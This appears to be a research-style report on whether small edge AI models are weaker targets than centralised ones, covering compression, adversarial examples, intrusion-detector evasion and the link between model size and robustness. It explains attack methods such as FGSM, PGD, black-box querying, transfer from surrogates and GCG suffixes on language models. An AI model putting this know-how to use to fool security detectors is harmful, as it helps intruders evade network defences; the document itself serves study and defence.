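# Lightweight AI models at the network edge as weaker targets than centralised models

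## What edge models are, how they are made small, and how attacks on them are measured

An edge model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that runs on or near the device that collects its input, such as a phone, a security camera, a network router or a factory sensor. A centralised model runs in a data centre, and its users reach it over a network. The best-known chatbots are centralised. Edge models get less attention but do a lot of routine work, such as detecting a spoken wake word, counting people at a door and checking coffee plants for disease.

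A device with little memory can only hold a small model. Many people in computer security think that small models on scattered devices are easier to attack than large ones in a data centre, but this view conflates several possible causes of weakness. A model might be weak because it has few parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights), because somebody compressed it badly, because the attacker owns the device it is on, or because thousands of identical copies share one flaw. Each of these explanations needs its own evidence, and some also apply to centralised models.

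### Where edge models run

The edge has no sharp boundary. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of machines from wearables to small data centres on industrial sites. Their only common feature is that they sit close to the source of the data. Their memory varies enormously, and it is the best single guide to what they can run.

The least powerful edge devices are microcontrollers, cheap chips that combine a processor with a little memory and have no full operating system. *TriCloudEdge* (2026) gives the example of a camera board that costs less than €10 and can do little more than detect that a face is in view. More powerful boards have a small graphics processor, draw between 5 and 25 watts and run ordinary Linux, according to *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026). *Closing the Semantic-Edge Gap* (Kamath, Mathur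 and colleagues, 2026) places the same class of board in gateways, which collect data from many sensors and pass it on. Phones now often have as much memory as these boards or more, as a list of models in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) shows.

| Device | Example | Working memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor | Cortex-M33 microcontroller | 256 KB | Kamath and colleagues |
| Microcontroller for vision | STM32F746 | 320 KB | Le and colleagues |
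| Cheap camera board | ESP32-CAM | 0.5–1 MB | *TriCloudEdge* |
| Edge graphics processor or gateway | Jetson Orin Nano class | 8 GB | Kamath and colleagues |
| Phone | iPhone 17, Galaxy S25 Ultra, Xiaomi 15 Ultra | 8, 12 and 16 GB | *Punching Above Their Weight* |
| Data-centre accelerator | NVIDIA V100 | 16 GB | Le and colleagues |

The V100 is an old chip. Current accelerators have several times as much memory, and a data centre can use many of them together to serve one model.

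A microcontroller has two kinds of memory, and a model can fail to fit in either. Flash memory stores the weights, even when the power is off. SRAM, which is fast but much smaller, holds the intermediate results while the model runs, and Le and colleagues identify it as the tightest limit on microcontrollers. They give the example of MobileNetV2, an image classifier that Google built for phones, which needs up to 1.7 MB of SRAM even after its weights and intermediate values have been reduced to 8 bits each. The STM32F746 microcontroller has only 320 KB, so a model for a chip like that has to be designed to be small.

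The main obstacle to running language models on phones is the memory their weights need. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a 7-billion-parameter model as about 13 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 7 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. Only the 4-bit version leaves comfortable room for everything else on a phone with 8 GB of memory.

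### Why owners choose the edge

Running a model locally avoids the delay of reaching a cloud server. Kamath and colleagues give 200 to 500 milliseconds for a round trip to a cloud model, which is tolerable in a chat but much too slow for a machine that must react at once. A local model also keeps working when the connection drops, and it saves money on bandwidth when the input is bulky, such as all-day video from a camera. It also helps with privacy. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, point to health care and finance, where rules often restrict the transfer of personal data to outside servers.

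The drawbacks for owners are a less capable model, more maintenance and less room to grow. The literature seems at first to disagree about whether security also suffers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues argue that local operation narrows the attack surface (the places where an attacker can get at a system) to the device itself. Wingarz and colleagues argue that it widens the attack surface, because every device that holds a model can be attacked. They are mostly considering different risks. The user's data is safer because data that never leaves a phone cannot leak from a network or a server, but the model sits on hardware that its maker does not control.

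### How engineers make a model small

One approach is to design a compact architecture from the start. Most of the computation in an image classifier goes into convolutions, which slide small filters over the picture. In an ordinary convolution with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels, each output channel applies a separate filter to every input channel, which takes 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights. MobileNet instead filters each channel separately (576 weights) and then mixes the channels (8,192 weights), for a total of 8,768. Designers can shrink the network further by making each layer narrower, or reduce its computation by feeding in smaller pictures. MCUNet, a family of networks for microcontrollers, goes further by combining an automatic search for an architecture that suits a given chip with software developed in tandem to run the network.

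Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities as well as from the correct labels. If the teacher rates a picture as 70% wolf, 25% husky and 5% fox, the student learns that wolves resemble huskies, which it could not learn from the label "wolf" alone.

Pruning removes the parts of a trained model that contribute least to its output. Unstructured pruning can delete a great many individual weights, but it leaves zeros scattered through the model. Maliakkal and colleagues note that the model then usually needs specialised hardware to run efficiently. Structured pruning removes whole filters, neurons or layers, leaving a smaller ordinary network that any chip can run faster. Engineers can prune in one step or in several rounds, with further training to recover lost accuracy.

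Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. It matters more than the other methods for the security questions, because almost every edge model goes through it and because it alters every weight slightly. The standard rule for turning a weight w into an integer q is

q = round(w / s) + z

where the scale s is the size of one step and the zero-point z is the integer that stands for zero. The device recovers an approximate weight as (q − z) × s. Take s = 0.02, z = 0 and w = 0.537. Then w / s is 26.85, which rounds to 27, and the device reads 27 back as 0.54. The weight has moved by 0.003. With this scale no weight inside the range can move by more than 0.01, half a step, and every weight between 0.53 and 0.55 ends up as the same 27.

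An 8-bit signed integer ranges from −128 to 127, so with a scale of s = 0.02 the rule covers weights from −2.56 to 2.54 and clips any weight outside that range to the nearest limit. A larger scale covers a wider range in coarser steps. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) describes a scheme of this kind that lets phone processors run a model using only integer arithmetic.

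Quantising to 8 bits usually reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly, but the loss depends on how the weights are scaled. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, quantised the weights of several image classifiers after training. The accuracy of the first MobileNet fell from 70.9% to 0.1% with one scale for each layer, but only to 70.4% with a separate scale for each filter, because the filters within a layer differ too much in range for a single step size to suit them all. ResNet-50, which has about six times as many parameters, lost almost no accuracy with either method. Using one scale per layer therefore harmed the small networks far more than the larger ones. The study measured accuracy on normal images, without an attacker.

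Engineers can also simulate the rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that still work once they are rounded. This is called quantisation-aware training, and it helps most at very low precision. Even with it, Krishnamoorthi found accuracy losses of 2% to 10% at 4 bits, with larger losses in smaller networks.

Pruning and quantisation can be combined. If pruning removes a fraction γ of the weights and quantisation stores the rest in b bits instead of 32, the model's size falls from M to roughly M × (1 − γ) × b / 32. Kamath and colleagues apply this formula to L-DeepSC, a system for transmitting text over wireless links, which its makers cut from 12.3 MB to 1.28 MB. With 8-bit weights, that reduction implies that pruning removed about 58% of the weights. The formula underestimates the final size because a sparse model also has to record which weights remain.

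### How a tiny change fools a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers usually limit the change with epsilon (ε), the most by which the attacker may change any single input value. For a picture with brightness values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 means that no value may change by more than 0.01. The attacker can change the digital file or, with less precision, the scene in front of the sensor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mentions stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs.

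Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.01. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, which raises each product by 0.001. No single change is noticeable, but together they raise the score by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, easily enough to tip a close decision. In general, if there are n inputs with an average weight size of m, and each input can change by at most ε, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when ε stays the same.

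Neural networks are more complicated than this scorer, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, because designers choose components that are easy to train. The argument does not depend on the model being small. Their best-known demonstration fooled GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of its day, with changes to pixel values of about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

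They also turned the argument into a method of attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is for an input x with correct label y and model weights θ. Its gradient with respect to x gives, for each input value, the direction in which the loss rises. The attacker moves every value by the full ε in that direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

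One step is quick to compute but crude, because the gradient may point elsewhere after even a short move. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The symbol Π stands for a correction after each step, in which the attacker moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has good experimental support but no proof, and it is a large part of why PGD became the usual benchmark.

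### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the gradient, and the attacker must have the model to compute it directly. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024), which tests attacks on quantised models for microcontrollers, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, including the scales and zero-points of a quantised model. A grey-box attacker sees only the probability that the model assigns to each class. A black-box attacker sees only the final decision. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" more loosely, for anything between full knowledge and almost none, so two studies with the same label may not be comparable.

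Knowing less about the model slows an attacker down but seldom makes the attack impossible. An attacker who can see the model's output probabilities can try small changes to an input and keep those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. If the attacker sees only the model's decisions, one approach is to start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original input while keeping it misclassified. In a third method, called transfer, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a surrogate, which is a copy or imitation of the target. These examples often work on the target as well.

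A model's accuracy under attack depends on how much the attacker knows about it. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transferred examples. Vassilev and colleagues present white-box attacks mainly as a way to test against the worst case, and call black-box attacks the most practical. That ranking is reasonable for a model behind a server, but less reassuring for an edge model inside a product that anybody can buy and take apart.

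### Reading the numbers

Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. Researchers also use attack success rate for language models, where the goal may be to get the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, known as a jailbreak. Some studies also report distortion, which is how much the attacker had to change the input.

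These measures can give different impressions of the same experiment. For example, a small model might get 80 out of 100 pictures right before an attack and 40 after it, while a large model gets 95 right before and 55 after. The large model's adversarial accuracy is 15 points higher, but so was its accuracy before the attack, and each model got 40 fewer pictures right. If success counts only the pictures that a model originally got right, the attack succeeded on 50% for the small model and 42% for the large one. Any claim that small models are weaker under attack should come with the accuracy of both models on clean inputs.

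Measured adversarial accuracy also depends on how strong the tester's attacks were, so it is only an upper bound that a better attack could lower. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of models by adversarial accuracy, was created in response to past overestimates. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. In one large comparison, AutoAttack gave lower accuracies than the original publications for almost all the defences tested. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still treats RobustBench and AutoAttack as the standard.

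Edge models are awkward to test this way. Costa and Pinto could not compute exact gradients for their integer-only networks, so they made the white-box examples on the full-precision version of each model and transferred them to the integer-only version. A low success rate in such a test can mean that the model is robust, or only that the attack had no useful gradient to follow, which is known as gradient masking.

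### Noise, attackers and the rest of the system

Engineers ordinarily call a camera robust if it copes with fog, dusk and a dirty lens. This robustness to natural noise is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker. In the scorer with 1,000 inputs, random changes of 0.01 up or down mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03, while an attacker's changes of the same size shift it by 1.

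Goodfellow and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits. With normal training, it got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. A manufacturer's field trials in bad weather therefore provide almost no evidence of how a model will perform under attack. Good adversarial accuracy doesn't guarantee good performance in fog either, because fog changes a picture by far more than a typical ε.

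Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that exploit how a model learns and computes from conventional attacks on the platform that runs it. If nobody has changed a camera's factory password, for example, an intruder can switch off its alerts without fooling the model. Wingarz and colleagues consider edge devices much less protected in this respect than centralised systems, where staff can monitor access and behaviour continuously.

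Research on edge models covers attacks and defences unevenly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 on attacks and defences for models that run on devices. About a third of the attack papers studied adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers addressed them, and half of the defence papers dealt with model theft. The complete absence of defences against adversarial attacks is probably due partly to the review's scope, since Costa and Pinto tested six such defences on models for microcontrollers.

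Weak device security also makes the model itself easier to attack. An intruder who reads the weights from a badly protected chip goes from black-box to white-box knowledge of the model and can then mount stronger attacks. Good device security prevents this, but it does not stop someone from holding a printed pattern up to the camera to fool the model.

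## The claim of Khan and Ghafoor (2024) and the case of network intrusion detection

The reference given for the claim that lightweight edge models are easier to attack than centralised ones is Khan and Ghafoor (2024). The article is probably *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Context of Network Security: Challenges and Solutions*, in the *Journal of Computational Intelligence and Robotics*, but searches found neither its text nor a record confirming the title and venue. It is therefore unknown whether Khan and Ghafoor ran an experiment, reviewed other people's work or simply asserted the point, and no finding below comes from them.

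We can still test the claim against other evidence. Judging by its title, the paper is about network security, where small models are already used in practice and attackers have an obvious reason to fool them.

### Three comparisons inside one claim

"Easier to attack than a large model" is ambiguous, because the large model might be any of three things.

The centralised model might be the full-size parent from which engineers made the small model by pruning or quantisation. To find out whether compression did any harm, a tester needs to run the same attack at the same ε on both versions, using the same test inputs, and measure each version's accuracy on clean inputs. The tester should also make adversarial examples separately for each version, since examples made on the parent may fail on the compressed copy only because they suit the parent better.

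The large model might instead be a different network trained separately for the same task. The question is then whether having few parameters makes a model vulnerable to attack. To test this, the tester has to change the size of the network while keeping its type, the training data and the input features the same. The tester also has to train the network several times at each size, since two runs of the same network can differ under attack.

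Finally, "large model" might mean a hosted service, and "small model" a device in its owner's hands. Even if the two ran identical weights, the device could be the easier target because its owner can open it up or query it in private for weeks. Adversarial accuracy at a fixed ε doesn't measure this difference in access. To measure it, the tester has to give each attacker realistic access and record how many queries, how much time and how much risk of discovery a successful attack involves.

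### Intrusion detectors on gateways and devices

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Older systems compare traffic with signatures of known attacks, so they miss new ones. Machine-learning detectors learn from labelled examples. They usually work on flows, each of which is all the packets in one exchange between two machines. Software summarises each flow as a few dozen numbers, such as duration, packet count and average packet size, and the model uses only those numbers to classify the flow as benign or malicious.

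With so few inputs, a detector can be tiny. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, built four detectors for industrial networks, of 4.7 to 7.9 KB each. A gateway is a good place for a detector because many of the sensors and cameras behind it cannot run their own security software. *Realguard*, which presents one such system, describes an earlier one, Passban, that ran on a cheap gateway board and detected several kinds of attack.

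Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning in Network Security*, argue that machine learning in network security faces a disproportionate threat from active attackers. An intrusion detector exists because attackers are already on the network, whereas nobody may ever try to fool a camera that counts people at a door.

### From altered features to real traffic

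Attacks on intrusion detectors use the same methods as attacks on image classifiers, such as FGSM, but alter the numbers that describe a malicious flow to make it look benign. Researchers normally rescale each feature first so that its standard deviation is 1, so ε is measured in standard deviations. If flow durations have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, ε = 0.08 allows a change of up to 0.8 seconds.

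A real attacker sends packets, though, and has no direct access to the numbers. Researchers call the numbers the feature space and the traffic itself the problem space. An attacker in the problem space can pad packets, delay them, split them or add dummy ones. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, mention a study of encrypted internet calls in which attackers hid traffic by padding, shifting and splitting it. Adding packets is easy, but leaving out the ones that carry the attack defeats the purpose. Each change also affects several features at once. Dummy packets, for example, raise the packet count and total bytes, and often the duration.

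FGSM does not preserve these links between features. If a scan consists of ten 60-byte packets, the minimum, average and maximum packet sizes are all 60 bytes and the standard deviation is 0. If raising the minimum and lowering the maximum both increase the detector's loss, FGSM does both and produces a flow whose smallest packet is larger than its largest. The detector may well classify this flow as benign, but nobody can send it.

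In a conference talk, *Using Machine Learning in Network Security*, Matrawy (2025) gave examples from his own group's tests. In one, the attack changed the address 172.31.66.5 to 172.31.66.0, which refers to a whole network rather than a machine on it. In another, it changed port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to 442. That port number is valid, but a firewall would probably block the traffic before it reached the detector. Some examples had TCP flags in a UDP packet. TCP uses these flags to mark the stages of the handshake that opens each connection, while UDP has neither. Other examples had the wrong number of flags for a handshake.

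Matrawy claims that published attacks are far from practical, not that detectors are safe from adversarial attacks. Alsaidlani and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies of industrial systems, add that whether an attack is realistic depends on the model's job. Altered readings have to stay consistent over time to get past an anomaly detector, and within physically plausible ranges to mislead a model that diagnoses faults. An attack on a controller needs testing with the feedback loop running, because the plant responds to what the controller does. Alsaidlani and colleagues also criticise the field for testing defences under simplified threat models.

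Test traffic that could not exist on a real network inflates the measured success of attacks on detectors of any size. It can also distort comparisons between larger and smaller models. If the larger model relies more heavily on addresses or flags that a real attacker cannot change, an attack in feature space will make that model look weaker than it is.

### A small detector against a larger one

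In one recent experiment, a small detector did better than larger ones under the same attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, trained five fully connected networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of traffic from simulated company networks, with 78 features per flow. The smallest network had one hidden layer of 64 units, and the largest had five hidden layers of up to 512 units. The researchers attacked all five with FGSM at increasing values of ε. The table gives recall (the share of malicious flows that each network still detected) and parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes.

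| Hidden layers | Parameters | No attack | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,100 | 100% | 99.8% | 93.3% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 13,500 | 100% | 97.8% | 88.5% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 43.1% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 145,000 | 100% | 95.4% | 53.9% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 153,000 | 99.9% | 59.2% | 24.6% | 0% |

All five networks were almost perfect before the attack, so clean accuracy does not explain their differences under attack. Overall accuracy would have hidden much of the damage. At ε = 0.10, the largest network missed every malicious flow but still had 80% accuracy, because about four in five flows were benign.

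elShehaby and Matrawy explain the result by the small number of features. In their view, 78 inputs give an attacker little to work with, so a shallow network resists well, while every extra layer makes the model more sensitive to small changes. An image has far more inputs, and even a shallow network is vulnerable. This fits the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many tiny changes add up. To check it, elShehaby and Matrawy trained networks with the same hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. There the deeper networks came out slightly ahead. At ε = 0.10 accuracy was 35% with one hidden layer, 50% with four and 45% with five. The digit results deserve less weight, however, because none of the networks got more than 91% of clean digits right, on a task where ordinary networks pass 97%.

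The intrusion detection result also has limits. The "large" network would take up only about 153 KB at 8 bits per parameter, which is still small enough for an edge device, so the experiment compares a very small model with a fairly small one. A stronger attack such as PGD might find weaknesses in the small network that FGSM missed. The paper also gives only one set of results per network, without repeated training runs, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

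The attack worked in feature space, with no check that real traffic could produce the altered flows. elShehaby and Matrawy defend this choice by arguing that every attack on real traffic ends up changing the features, so a test in feature space covers it. Their argument supports a finding that a detector is robust, because if no change within ε fools it, no traffic that causes such a change can either. But a change that does fool the detector may not correspond to any possible traffic, so the collapse of the largest network could overstate its vulnerability to real attacks.

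Even with these reservations, the experiment is a counterexample to any general rule that fewer parameters make a model easier to fool. But among image classifiers, where researchers have tested a much wider range of sizes, smaller models are often easier to fool.

### Detectors of equal size can differ widely

Hakim and colleagues attacked their four detectors with HopSkipJump, a black-box attack. They used 100 flows from Edge-IIoTset, a collection of traffic from industrial and household devices. Before the attack, all four detectors classified 94% or 95% of the flows correctly. Under attack, the decision tree and the small convolutional network lost 44 or 45 percentage points, while the small fully connected network and the small recurrent network lost 88 points and ended at 6%. The fully connected network is 4.7 KB and the convolutional one 4.8 KB, so size cannot explain the difference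 between them. Hakim and colleagues attacked no large model, so their results do not show that small detectors are weaker against attack than large ones.

There are also reasons to doubt the exact figures. All 16 features in this study are yes-or-no values, such as whether a flag is set or whether the destination port falls in a certain range. Any change short of a full flip gives a value that no real flow can have, and the description of the attack includes no step that corrects for this. HopSkipJump also has to start from an input that the model puts in a different class from the flow being attacked. If its random starting points all landed in one class, it could not attack the flows in that class, and in a balanced sample about half of the flows would stay unchanged. That may be why two of the detectors kept about half of their accuracy.

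The same study found that the detectors also failed without an attacker altering anything. When Hakim and colleagues ran the trained models on traffic from two other networks, the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.97 to between 0.18 and 0.28 on one network and between 0.09 and 0.13 on the other. On the first network, attacks made up 10.6% of all traffic and 10.7% of the decision tree's alerts, so an alert gave almost no information about whether the traffic was an attack.

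The cause was that the decision tree had learned a shortcut. It relied most on whether a flow had no destination port, which was true of 40.5% of the attack traffic in its training data but only 0.4% in the first new network. An intruder who happens to use a different kind of attack avoids that cue without computing a gradient, and all the resulting traffic is valid. Larger models can have this problem too. Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work on company networks in which detectors fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance when researchers applied them to another dataset.

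The type of model matters in other experiments as well. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of more than 1.2 million flows. The forest was the most accurate on clean traffic, at 99.98%, but fell to about 27% at ε = 0.01, while the convolutional network kept 95.5%. Forests have no gradient, so Raj and colleagues attacked theirs with a normally weaker method, using examples transferred from the convolutional network.

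Their explanation is that a tree splits on sharp thresholds, so a tiny change can push a value across one. The choice of features may have made the problem worse. The 30 features include the flow's identifier and timestamp, which carry little information about how an attack behaves but can help a model recognise flows from the same recording. A forest that relies on them could score almost perfectly in the laboratory but fail when an attack changes them slightly.

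### Compressed detectors

There is less evidence comparing compressed detectors with the larger models they were made from. Non-exhaustive searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that attacked both. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) had a suitable pair of models in *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security*. They trained a detector across four simulated devices that shared updates but not their data, then used distillation, pruning and quantisation to shrink it from 0.78 MB to 0.064 MB. They did not report how either model performed under attack and left robustness to future work.

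The results of Park and colleagues on clean traffic show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. In one table, the "baseline" comes from an unstable training run and detects 46.7% of attacks, while the compressed model detects 93.85%. Park and colleagues credit the improvement to fixing the training, which they did before compressing anything. Further compression lowered performance. Their best version at 38 KB had an F1 score of 97.6%, while two versions at 14 KB scored 77.6% and 86.7%. The better of these two was originally trained with simulated quantisation. A detector this small may miss more attacks even when nobody tries to evade it.

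### A gateway against a hosted service

No study here compares a deployed edge detector with a hosted one under realistic attack, but some of what an attacker needs is clear enough. *A Comprehensive Review* (2026), a survey of attacks on intrusion detectors, reports that one black-box method takes thousands of queries for each altered flow. If the detector is in somebody else's data centre, each query is live traffic that might raise an alert, and the attacker has to guess the verdict from what happens to the connection. To attack an edge detector, someone can buy the same model of gateway, run those queries at home and watch the result.

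The attacker may not need the target device. *Lightweight Security-by-Design for TinyML Models in Constrained Embedded Environments* cites tests in which adversarial examples prepared on a powerful computer also fooled models running on a microcontroller board and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Such examples can transfer to hosted models too, so owning a gateway helps the attacker mainly by providing an exact copy of the model to prepare them on.

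Defence is also harder on a small device. Alsaidlani and colleagues found that existing defences need a lot of computing power, which industrial devices often lack. The operator of a hosted detector can add a second model to check the first, or retrain often on recent traffic. Matrawy reports that continuous retraining may limit the effect of attacks, even without adversarial examples in the new training data. A detector on a gateway gets that benefit only if its maker keeps sending updates and the gateway installs them.

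## Model size and robustness, and how small models can be trained to resist attacks

In elShehaby and Matrawy's tests on network traffic, the smallest detector resisted attack best. In work on images, large models more often do better, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where its answer changes from one class to another. An accurate classifier only needs each input to lie on the correct side of the boundary, but a robust one also needs every altered version of that input an attacker could make to lie on the same side, which may take a more complicated boundary than a small model can produce.

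### Why robustness may need more capacity

Suppose an input has two values, so it is a point on a plane. Two inputs of class A lie at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and one of class B lies at (1, 0.5). A horizontal line at height 0.25 separates the classes. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.4, each point becomes a square of possible inputs. The A squares reach up to a height of 0.4, and the B square between them reaches down to 0.1, so no straight line can separate the classes. The squares don't overlap, so a robust boundary exists, but it has to pass over one A square, dip under the B square and rise again over the other A square. A model limited to straight lines can therefore classify all three original points correctly, but it can't withstand every attack of this size.

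Mądry and colleagues made this argument and tested it on handwritten digits. They began with a tiny convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify ordinary digits accurately, but when the researchers trained them on strong adversarial examples instead, some of them assigned every digit to the same class. The loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks grew.

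Bubeck and Sellke (2021) gave a mathematical version of the argument in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns a model's steepness (formally, its Lipschitz constant), which is how much the output can change for a given change in the input. A small change to the input cannot do much to a model that is nowhere steep. Fitting n training examples takes roughly n parameters, but they proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of values in each input. With p parameters, the steepness is at least of the order of √(nd / p).

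CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 154 million. A version of MobileNetV2 for these images has only 2.3 million parameters. Ignoring constants, the theorem implies that this model would be far too small to fit the data smoothly.

The proof depends on isoperimetry, a condition on how the data are spread out, and real pictures may not satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition and proves a weaker bound, √(n / p). Under that bound, a number of parameters proportional to n might be enough for a smooth fit, and MobileNetV2 has 46 parameters per training picture. Theorists have since extended results of this kind to the loss functions that classifiers commonly use, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026). All of these results are lower bounds, so they rule out smooth fits by models that are too small, but they don't guarantee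 that a larger model will be smooth, and they don't predict accuracy under attack.

### Adversarial training

The standard way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two parts:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the change δ to an input x with label y that makes the loss L as large as possible for the current weights θ. The outer part is the training, which looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E) over the data. The trainer runs PGD on each picture in a batch against the current model, then updates the weights on the results. The trainer has to run the attack again for each batch because every update changes the model's weak points.

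Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation, because ten steps of PGD need ten gradient computations before each ordinary training update. FGSM needs only one, but Mądry and colleagues found that for large ε, networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

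Without adversarial training, extra size seems to provide little real protection. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which solves an optimisation problem to find a small change to the input that fools the model. The wider networks had smaller gradients, so their apparent robustness was probably gradient masking.

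Strong attacks usually defeat an ordinarily trained network completely, whatever its size. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) reports that two such networks trained on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and the much smaller MobileNetV2, both scored 0% under PGD with ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. Such a test can hardly show that the smaller model is less robust, because the larger one also scores 0%.

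### Size and attack success in image classifiers

The broadest recent comparison of sizes covers 36 published image classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, counted how often an attack made each model misclassify a picture that it had originally got right. They then fitted a line to the averages:

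attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

For a model with 25 million parameters (a logarithm of 7.40), the formula gives a rate of about 42%. For 1 billion parameters, it gives about 21%. The rate falls by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Large models also tend to have more training data, but this explains little of the trend. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in parameters still lowered the rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5.

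The average covers random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds, corruptions such as blur and snow, and artistic renderings such as sketches. These are attacks only loosely, however, because none involves a search for the change that best fools a particular model. The formula measures how well models cope with unusual pictures more than how well they resist an attacker. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work, though they cite earlier research in which larger models generally did better under AutoAttack too.

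Models of the same size also differed. Four versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, had identical architectures but different training data, and their average rates ranged from 18.5% to 27.1%. A Swin V2 model with 198 million parameters had a rate of 16.8%, where the formula predicts 30%. Targeted training also helped small models. The researchers trained ResNet50, which has 25.6 million parameters, for three further epochs (passes through the training data) on a mixture of clean and masked pictures. Two mask shapes not used in this training fooled the original network on 38.7% and 46.8% of pictures, but the retrained versions on less than 16%. The benefit did not carry over to masks in new colours.

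The study did not cover the smallest edge models. Its smallest classifier would take up about 20 MB at 8 bits per parameter, far more than a microcontroller can hold, and there is no good reason to assume that the relationship between size and robustness stays the same in smaller models.

### Size in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did use optimised attacks, and over a much wider range of model sizes. They turned Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. They did the same with the newer Qwen2.5 models for four of those tasks. Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and uses the model's gradients to choose them.

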